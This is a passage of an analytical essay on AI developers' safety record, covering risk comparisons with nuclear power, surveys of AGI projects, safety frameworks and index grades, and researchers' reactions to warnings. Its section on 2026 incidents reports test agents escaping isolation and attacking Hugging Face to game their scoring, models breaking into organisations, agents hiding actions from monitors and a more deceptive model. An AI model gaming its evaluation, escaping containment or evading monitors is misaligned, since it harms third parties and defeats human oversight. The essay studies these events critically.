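Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent in a decade comes to at least 1 per cent a year, which is 100 times the American guideline and 50 times the British limit. Damage to a reactor core often kills nobody, as at Three Mile Island in 1979. Extinction would kill more than 160 million times as many people as the accident in the British rule. IDM notes that under many risk-management frameworks, even a 10 per cent chance of a lesser catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable".

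Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, thinks AI developers should have to convince a regulator that their systems are safe enough before starting them up, as operators of nuclear reactors do. Bostrom lists him among the writers who compare AGI to Russian roulette. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers has a 17 per cent chance of firing, which is close to the mean answer in AI Impacts' last two surveys.

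Defenders of AGI can answer that nuclear limits are strict because there are other ways to make electricity, and that strict limits can cause deaths. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's decision to close nuclear plants led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants ran more and polluted the air. Bostrom would say that limiting AGI without counting the people AGI might save would repeat the mistake on a far larger scale. This is a good reason not to copy the nuclear limits exactly. But extinction would be irreversible, whereas Germany could reopen a plant or build a new one.

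Nuclear engineers can also estimate their risk by studying how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail and working out which combinations of failures would melt the core. Nobody can yet do this for an AGI, so a developer could not show that it met Russell's standard even if its system were safe. Russell would still put the burden of proof on the developer, as a nuclear regulator would on an operator whose engineers put the chance of a meltdown anywhere between 1 and 25 per cent.

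## Whether AGI developers attend to safety: the record

Nobody can yet calculate how likely an AGI is to cause a catastrophe, but outsiders can look at what its builders do to prevent one. Builders who face the charge of irresponsibility often reply that they already attend to safety. They may mean any of four things:

1. They are concerned, in the sense that their leaders believe the danger is real.
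2. They do safety research.
3. They follow binding limits, which are rules that forbid them to train or release a model in certain conditions, and which they can't drop when obeying becomes expensive.
4. They have adequate safeguards, which are precautions that actually prevent the harm.

A company can be concerned about safety and do excellent research without having limits or adequate safeguards. On 20 April 2010, executives of BP and Transocean were visiting the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. That night the well blew out and eleven people died. The executives evidently cared about safety, but the crew's record of avoiding injuries like slips and falls was not evidence that the well was safe.

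A builder can also be safe without much effort. Goertzel followed no binding limits in 2010, but his systems were too weak to hurt anybody. The frontier developers' systems are no longer so weak, so the charge against them is mostly about limits and safeguards. Evidence that they are concerned may even support a charge of recklessness, because it suggests they know about the risk.

### What AGI projects were doing in 2017 and 2020

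*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to count how many AGI projects worked on safety. Baum searched 11 earlier technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, two online lists of projects and the web. He found 45 projects in 30 countries, and most of the projects were not active on safety. Companies usually said they wanted to benefit humanity, while universities usually said they wanted to advance knowledge. Baum also found that the companies were more likely to work on safety.

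Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the search in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, using more sources, including the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub, and found 72 projects in 37 countries. They read what each project had published and recorded whether it had a dedicated safety effort, merely acknowledged the issue, or dismissed it. They also recounted the 2017 projects by the same rules, adding 25 that the first search had missed.

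| | Projects | Dedicated safety work | Acknowledged the issue | Dismissed it | Too little published to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, original list | 45 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 26 |
| 2017, longer list | 70 | 16 | 11 | 4 | 39 |
| 2020 | 72 | 18 | 12 | 4 | 38 |

On the longer list, the share of projects with dedicated safety work barely changed, from 23 per cent in 2017 to 25 per cent in 2020. The original list gave a higher 2017 figure, 29 per cent, only because most of the projects the first search missed had no such work, so comparing that figure with 2020 would misleadingly show a fall.

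The last column has the largest figure in every row. Someone building an AGI in his spare time may worry a great deal about safety and never write anything down. Fitzgerald and colleagues accept that their figures may therefore exaggerate the neglect of safety, but still consider them strong evidence that neglect was widespread. On the other hand, they set no minimum size for a safety effort, and they counted a project with a dedicated effort as active on safety even if it also argued that other people's worries were misguided.

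The table also gives a hobbyist the same weight as DeepMind, although the largest projects had more than 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest. Most projects showed no sign of working on safety, but DeepMind and OpenAI, which later became frontier developers, were already collaborating on safety research. The researchers also left out teams that worked only on deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, unless a team said it was trying to build AGI. As a result, many people whose work contributed to those systems were not counted.

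Goertzel's OpenCog, whose builders had been accused of preparing a Holocaust, is among the 30 projects that either worked on safety or acknowledged the issue. Many of the other 42 projects had drawn no insults.

### Safety frameworks and the pledges to pause

The surveys did not measure limits or safeguards, and in 2020 few projects had built anything that needed them. The frontier developers of 2026 have, and they publish much more about how they manage the danger. Most have a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and explains how the company will test for them and what precautions it will take if a model has them. They also publish a system card with each major model, which reports what the tests found.

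These documents contain a lot of real research. They can also be frank about a model's faults, though a company can publish such a report and release the model anyway. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn, was the lead writer of the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable public model. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* describes that card as "screaming that things are horribly wrong".

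A framework becomes a binding limit only if somebody can tell when a model has crossed a threshold and has the power to stop it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, found problems with both. Many thresholds are described in words rather than numbers, so the company must judge whether a model has met them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on risky models, but the company's leaders can override it. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear who could halt a release against the executives' wishes. xAI has no procedure that links crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

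The loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows that letting managers have the last word can be harmful. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against launching in such cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. The company's experts gave the right advice but had no power to stop the launch.

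Anthropic once had something closer to a binding limit. In its 2023 policy, it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It removed the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model gives some support to this change, because it implies that a leading developer can only be as careful as its lead allows. But Anthropic must have known in 2023 that it had rivals, and it still made the promise without that condition. A promise to pause is also only useful when a company has strong reasons not to pause. Anthropic withdrew its promise in the same half-year that, according to the Future of Life Institute, AI systems began to cross thresholds that the companies themselves thought too dangerous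 for unrestricted release. It did at least change the policy openly, which is better than breaking the promise in secret.

The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that voluntary safeguards have begun to erode before governments have replaced them with anything durable.

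Around the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the index, all three made this conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms everyone can verify. They did not define what would trigger the pause, what would end it, or who would decide. A company risks very little by promising to stop once all its rivals have stopped, because it may never have to.

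Legislators have begun to make these frameworks binding, but the companies still write them. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A developer may still change its framework, including by removing a limit it had set for itself, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### The AI Safety Index

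The index grades each company in six areas, using 37 indicators that range from watermarks on AI-generated images to plans for controlling a superintelligence. The institute gathered evidence from public documents and sent the nine companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Reviewers then gave letter grades in the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged them. The table shows the overall grades from July 2026 and the grades in three of the six areas.

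| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | F |

The three leading companies did best at telling the public about their work and worst at preparing to control systems at least as capable as humans. Existential safety was the weakest area across the industry. The reviewers acknowledged some constructive attempts but judged them "entirely inadequate". They also questioned the companies' heavy reliance on studying a model's inner workings and reading its written reasoning, because a company that detects a dangerous plan still has to be able to stop it.

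The overall grade is a plain average of the six areas, so it hides this weakness. Anthropic could have scored zero for existential safety and still received a C+. Someone who fears extinction can therefore skip the first column of grades and read the last, which matters little to someone who mainly worries about privacy.

The institute is not a neutral party. It organised the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause. Under one of its indicators, companies get credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company that thinks such a ban would be a mistake therefore loses marks for its opinion. Under another, companies get credit for answering the institute's own questionnaire. However, both indicators are in the information-sharing category, where the leading companies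 did well, so they cannot explain the low grades for existential safety.

Secrecy is a bigger problem. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish a company with poor safeguards from one that says little about good safeguards, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. For example, it can't assess how well a company protects its models from theft. xAI stopped answering the questionnaire this time and its grade fell from D to F, but part of that fall may reflect the missing answers rather than worse safety practices.

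Small changes in the grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it scored 2.28 and a C+ begins at 2.3. The institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. Large differences are more informative. Mistral scored 0.33 and Anthropic 2.66, and Mistral would need a great deal of good practice that the grades missed to be level with Anthropic. This gives some independent support to the claim by Anthropic's defenders that it is more careful than its rivals, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is careful enough.

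### The incidents of 2026

The institute stopped gathering evidence on 3 June. Less than six weeks later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main goal was to find out how the test was scoring them so that they could game it.

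The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not work out until 20 July that the attackers were probably its own agents, which it was supposed to be monitoring.

OpenAI then did several things that a careless company would have avoided. It invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, to investigate. It also began a broad review of its other models' activity. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of those incidents may have been trivial, but OpenAI would not have needed a review to find them if it had been monitoring its agents properly.

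Whatever one thinks of superintelligence, OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate for the systems it already had. It had safety researchers, a framework and a long series of system cards, but they did not prevent hundreds of its agents from attacking another company. Optimists may be right that the agents were pursuing a better score rather than power, and that OpenAI has learned from the experience.

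The danger also came from inside the company, where frameworks have usually been weakest. Using evidence from before the attack, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before, rather than after, using a model widely inside the company. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a wider complaint from Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two research fellows who wrote a paper with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They say that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". It is hard to know how much weight to give this without knowing which safeguards and companies they mean, but it fits what happened in July.

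Other companies have had failures like OpenAI's. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, some as early as April. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches of real organisations. The companies deserve credit for their honesty. But it is difficult to attribute the attack on Hugging Face to one unusually careless company when Anthropic, which has the best safety grade, had a similar failure.

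### The pauses and how they ended

The strongest evidence that developers attend to safety is that some of them paused some of their training. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error, for several weeks that summer.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It then set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, so that it could find the holes before another model did. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found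 ways to communicate with one another when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping.

This was a serious exercise, and other companies that use the same software will benefit from it. OpenAI reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. But this does not rule out a route that agents could exploit with some effort, and the agents OpenAI trains next will be more capable than the ones it used for the test.

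Outsiders could not check whether 11 days was long enough. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. On 22 October, METR and Redwood had reported several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified this.

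In aviation, an outside regulator can impose a pause and decide when it ends. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people, American regulators grounded the plane in March 2019 and did not let it fly again until November 2020, after they had approved Boeing's changes. OpenAI's incident killed nobody and may not have justified a pause of anything like 20 months, but nobody outside the company had the power to extend it. OpenAI's pauses therefore show concern, and they led to better safeguards, but they were not binding limits.

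OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. A company that cared only about money would have released it. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that safety tests can change what a frontier developer does.

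But cancelling a release doesn't make a model safer to keep inside the company, which is where the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI also released a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day, while training of its most capable models was still paused. If Sol had passed the tests that Astra failed, this was reasonable, and it shows that a company can withhold one model without giving up much of its business.

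OpenAI had promised to admit outside evaluators, but it did not name the first of them until mid-November, too late to help with any of this. If they had come earlier and had good access, they could have told the public whether OpenAI was right to restart on 1 October.

### What the companies reward

Employees know things about a company that its frameworks leave out, such as who gets promoted and what happens to someone who asks for a delay. Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the drafting of its current safety framework, thought the company's main problem was its culture. He wrote that its approach to safety starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, and that the moment calls for a humility that does not come naturally to people who have succeeded through extreme confidence.

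As far as he knew, he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience of keeping aircraft in the air, preventing nuclear meltdowns, or stopping the financial system from collapsing. The company had hired people who could imagine what a superintelligence might do, but apparently nobody who had prevented ordinary disasters for a living, though it could easily have afforded to.

Mowshowitz notes that Robinson isn't particularly worried about extinction, so a reader who rejects the whole argument about superintelligence can still accept what Robinson says about carelessness. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, so he clearly wanted attention. But Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, publicly called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". He added that practices that had worked a year earlier, for weaker models, could no longer prevent serious incidents.

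Others defended OpenAI's practice of releasing models and fixing problems as they appear, which the company calls iterative deployment. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name roon called it a massive success, and argued that if people have now learned that going much further is too dangerous, they learned it from iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, regretted helping to popularise the idea. He accepted learning from experience what a company can learn in no other way, but objected to releasing products with flaws the company already knew about, because that teaches it nothing new and only gets the product out sooner.

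Brundage's distinction seems right, and it improves on the general argument about trial and error. A company may have acted responsibly if it discovers an unexpected flaw after a careful release, but it can't claim to be experimenting when it releases a system with a flaw it has already described in its own system card.

OpenAI replied to Robinson that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It had recently done both. But its agents had attacked another company in July, so at least one group of its models was then more capable than it could secure.

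OpenAI's safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, left, and around the time of Robinson's resignation the company dismissed three safety researchers. It said they had violated its rules on handling sensitive information. The dismissals may have been justified, but outsiders can't tell without knowing what the researchers did. Even a justified dismissal can make colleagues more hesitant to speak to anyone outside the company. The Future of Life Institute found a similar problem at Meta, which has a reasonable whistleblower policy but has enforced an agreement that forbids a former employee from criticising the company.

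Anthropic seems to be better in this respect. Mowshowitz writes that it works hard at its safety culture, and that talking to its technical staff can be very different from talking to people at other companies. He has met people there who expect to "muddle through" because they think they run things more competently than their rivals. That confidence looks misplaced, since Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests.

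Palisade Research, the non-profit that interviewed current and former employees about extinction, also asked them about their employers. Their main complaint, which supplied the headline of the Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, suggests that the companies reward speed. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong invited viewers to be suspicious of what she said about marketing, because the company pays her.

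The interviews are weak evidence of how common these views are. Palisade had filmed 22 people and published 12 of the interviews when SMARTmania reported on them. Only one of the 12, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic. He left because he thought AI needed proper government oversight, and he has also led Palisade. The series therefore contains almost no independent testimony about Anthropic, which claims to be the most careful company.

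One informed person's testimony can be good evidence of what companies could do, because it can show that an excuse is too convenient. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much of the danger is a coordination problem, and that they could simply stop on their own. Most of them say they can't stop alone, and Anthropic rewrote its policy partly on that assumption. Yet OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September without waiting for its rivals, and it was still one of the leading companies when it started again. This suggests that a company can pause at least briefly without losing the race.

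## How AI researchers have responded to warnings: the evidence

In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers suggested reassuring the public that machines were unlikely to escape human control. In 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta joined more than 1,300 other employees of AI companies in asking for a way to slow their field down. Opinion has clearly moved towards the people who gave the warnings, but it is much less clear whether blunt warnings helped this shift, held it back, or made no difference.

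People who advise restraint predict that blunt warnings will alienate researchers, which could mean that researchers come to dislike the people who warn them or that they take the danger less seriously. There is plenty of evidence of dislike, but little that it made researchers care less about safety, though someone who quietly lost interest would leave little record of it.

### Scepticism before 2015

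Some researchers felt uneasy about AI before their field formally discussed its risks. Kuipers wrote in 2006 that the technologies he worked with scared him on some days. But he did not worry much, because he expected a human-level AI left running at electronic speed over a weekend to go insane from boredom.

Two years later Eric Horvitz of Microsoft set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. He was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, including Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed in 1975 on precautions for experiments with recombinant DNA.

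In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. They wrote that novels and films had fuelled the public's fears. One group of panellists suggested telling outsiders about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Still, the panel recommended some work that people who believed the warnings would also have wanted. It wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could judge how likely one was.

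Bart Selman, the other chair, later wrote in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel felt they were "too alarmist". This is good first-hand evidence that the tone and source of a warning can count against it. But the chairs also wrote that AI scientists themselves found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing, which gave the panel another reason for calm. Researchers who have struggled for years with basic problems are likely to doubt a warning about superintelligence, however politely it is put.

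Others were both annoyed and persuaded. In a phone call that Karnofsky and Tallinn wrote up in 2011, Tallinn recalled a talk by Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer. Looks had told other developers to listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Tallinn, an admirer of the Singularity Institute, was reporting the remark second-hand. He added that the AI developers he talked to were not necessarily aware of the problem at all, and the warnings could not have alienated any who hadn't heard them.

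Amodei, then a young physicist, was also on the call. Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb, but Amodei doubted that the comparison fitted. He thought the Institute's ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they would probably not apply to what actually happened. The Institute's case did not convince him in 2011, but he now runs Anthropic and has asked the whole industry to slow down.

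Gentler warnings also failed. In January 2013 the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price wrote in the New York Times about machines that might design smarter machines. He granted that people might never work out how to build them, but asked whether readers would bet their grandchildren on it. Dechter (2013), in *Is AI scary?*, replied that he was "not remotely worried". He had worked for months on an AI algorithm and thought this made his pessimism about AI informed. Price had not accused anyone, so his tone can't explain the reply.

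### Puerto Rico and the argument over Etzioni's survey

The warnings grew louder in 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race, and Musk compared building AI to summoning a demon. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had helped to found, invited AI builders from universities and companies to San Juan for a long weekend with experts in economics, law and ethics. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that the organisers kept the media out and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission, so that people could speak candidly.

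The open letter that followed, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was very mild. It called the potential benefits of AI "huge" and recommended research on how to gain them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". It did not mention extinction or accuse anyone of recklessness. By 11 January, more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They included Yudkowsky, all three founders of DeepMind, and Dietterich, by then AAAI's president. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time AI Magazine printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* at the end of the year, and the total later passed 11,000.

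At least four members of the sceptical 2009 panel signed the letter. AI Magazine credited it to ten people, including Horvitz and Selman (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015). But Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* also lists LeCun as a signatory, and he thinks the danger of an AI takeover is overblown. Since Yudkowsky and LeCun could both sign the letter, signing it is weak evidence of what either of them believed.

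The letter did help make safety a normal subject for computer scientists. Musk gave $10 million for research grants that month. In 2016 Amodei and five colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which discussed accidents using examples like a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. They argued that people could discuss such accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios.

Many researchers still found the alarm absurd. Ng, another member of the 2009 panel, said in 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Etzioni, who by then ran the Allen Institute for AI, went further in September 2016, arguing in MIT Technology Review that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

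Etzioni had asked AAAI's fellows, a group of distinguished researchers, when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. Of the 80 who answered, none expected it within 10 years, 6 expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 expected it to take more than 25 years, and 20 said it would never come. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that November, in an article whose title began "Yes, We Are Worried". They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

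They were right. Etzioni's title made a claim about danger, but his figures only support a claim about when superintelligence will arrive. Someone who expects it in 40 years may still worry about it a great deal, since their children will be alive then.

His survey does contain some evidence of alienation. He quoted one fellow who called Bostrom a professional scaremonger. But Bostrom writes in a measured, academic style, so the fellow was probably objecting to his claims rather than his tone. If so, someone with Bostrom's views could have avoided the insult only by not stating them.

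### The statements of 2023 and 2025

The reaction to the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause was angrier. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported a controversy over listed signatories, including LeCun, who denied having signed. The letter had cited work on the harms of language models by four researchers, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender. The four accused the letter of "fearmongering and AI hype" and of ignoring the people AI systems were already hurting.

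Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it and LeCun did not. The statement's reception suggests that many researchers could accept a warning about extinction if it did not blame them for the danger.

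It also produced a backlash. *Nature* published an editorial that summer telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's complaint that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive, and quotes critics in the Washington Post who thought such claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". Most of the criticism reflected a fear that talk of extinction would draw attention away from biased software and fake videos, a claim researchers have since tested.

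*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) responds to the book Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025 and to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity within a few years. It examines each link in the argument from an intelligence explosion to lethal misalignment. El Louadi is a critic who teaches at a management school in Tunis, not an AI developer, but such a detailed critique still counts as engagement with the argument. The bluntness of the warnings may have helped by making the claim hard to ignore.

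More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety. Anybody could sign, so the total is a better measure of public support than of AI researchers' opinions.

### The employees' letter of 2026

Only employees of frontier AI companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, which appeared on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day. Some of the companies' leaders had signed, but 267 of the first-day signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026).

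The signers' only request was that the American government back international work on technology and forms of governance that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their stated reason was that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. The Decoder noted that the signers agreed on little else.

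Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a breakdown of signatories by company, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These percentages understate support among researchers, because the companies also employ lawyers, salespeople and accountants. They also leave out people who shared the letter's view but never saw it or preferred not to sign.

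Soares called the letter "softpedaling". He objected to its opening, which says that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this is not guaranteed. He wrote that a bridge would be closed at once if experts disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent, and that its engineers would look bad if they began by praising the better commutes. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter's wording was softer than the facts warranted but defended it because people could sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger.

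One signer from OpenAI, writing as viemccoy, supports him. They called the letter the first of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable", and said they did not favour stopping. This employee would presumably not have signed a blunter letter. Yet some signers used strong language themselves. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, described a "deadly race" towards an intelligence explosion and compared it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, much as Yudkowsky did in 2008.

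A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He had read warnings about AI for more than a decade, and had written some himself, but he used that word to describe an incident at his own company. He later said on a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

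Coxon's resignation that September is the best evidence that a blunt warning can work. The Cyprus Mail calls it the turning point in the events that led the heads of the largest AI companies to ask for a slowdown. Amodei was the first to ask, four days after Coxon's posts. But in his essay he gave other reasons, faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody outside Anthropic can say whether he would have published it that week without Coxon. The best-known hostile replies came from people who are not AI researchers. For example, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, dismissed the idea of a pause.

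### What researchers say when someone asks them

Public statements come from people who chose to speak. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, tried to learn what ordinary researchers thought by interviewing 97 of them in February and March 2022. Gates picked 92 of the 97 from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences, and the invitation did not mention AI safety.

Gates calmly gave AI researchers the example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money, and said that programmers find it hard to turn such wishes into mathematics. Gates then asked what they made of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 who responded, 55 said at some point in the conversation that the argument was valid and 58 said at some point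 that it was invalid, so at least 18 said both.

Some objectors expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or to catch faults in testing. Others said that humans have bad goals too. Hardly anyone disagreed because they felt insulted. Most researchers in reinforcement learning accepted the argument, while fewer than half of those in computer vision or language did, though the groups were small. Reinforcement learning researchers may have seen the problem more often, because programs that learn by trial and error often find ways to cheat.

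Gates contacted the researchers again five or six months later. Of those who answered, 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said they had done something new at work because of it. These figures are strikingly high for a single conversation, but they probably overstate its effect. People were reporting their own change of mind to the person who had tried to interest them, few of the researchers Gates invited had agreed to take part, and there was no comparison group. Gates also sometimes skipped questions with people who seemed frustrated. The interviews show that a patient conversation can reach many researchers, but a blunt one might have worked as well or better.

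Several interviewees who did not want to work on alignment said they would need to see examples of the problem in existing systems, and four years later many published examples were available.

Gates and a colleague then ran a small pilot study in which 28 researchers rated introductions to AI safety on how much they liked them, how far they agreed with them and how informative they were. They gave the highest ratings to writing by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who had worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Carlsmith's long philosophical report on the risk of catastrophe came near the bottom, although people already worried about AI thought highly of it. In their comments, the researchers asked for evidence and for authors from their own field, and complained about speculation and an emphasis on fear.

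Readers of the study found a serious flaw in taking this result as support for the advice to speak mildly. Steinhardt's essays say little about extinction, so researchers may have liked them because they made a less controversial claim. The study also could not separate the effect of the text from that of its author's standing. Testing that would require giving people the same text under different names.

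Field came closer to a proper experiment. He surveyed 111 experts and randomly assigned each of them one of four readings. Three were a piece by Stuart Russell, a warning from 2000 by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI. The fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as that catastrophic risks are overstated.

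Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, yet the dramatic account changed opinions about as little as the WIRED article. One participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". The experiment gives no sign that alarming texts backfire and no good evidence that they work. Only 87 people continued after the reading, about 22 for each text, and a study that small could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction. The texts also differed in author, subject and length as well as tone.

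In the same survey, before the reading, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120, so if everyone answered both questions, at least one in five agreed with both statements. These researchers may find Yudkowsky irritating and still want their colleagues to be careful.

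### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

The complaint in *Nature* was that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The participants were members of the public, not AI researchers, so the results cannot show whether warnings alienate researchers.

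Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, some saw five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and some saw five about AI's benefits. A control group saw none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in later experiments, how likely and serious those outcomes were.

The headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The rating for present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase may be due to chance. People in every group thought present harms more likely than catastrophe.

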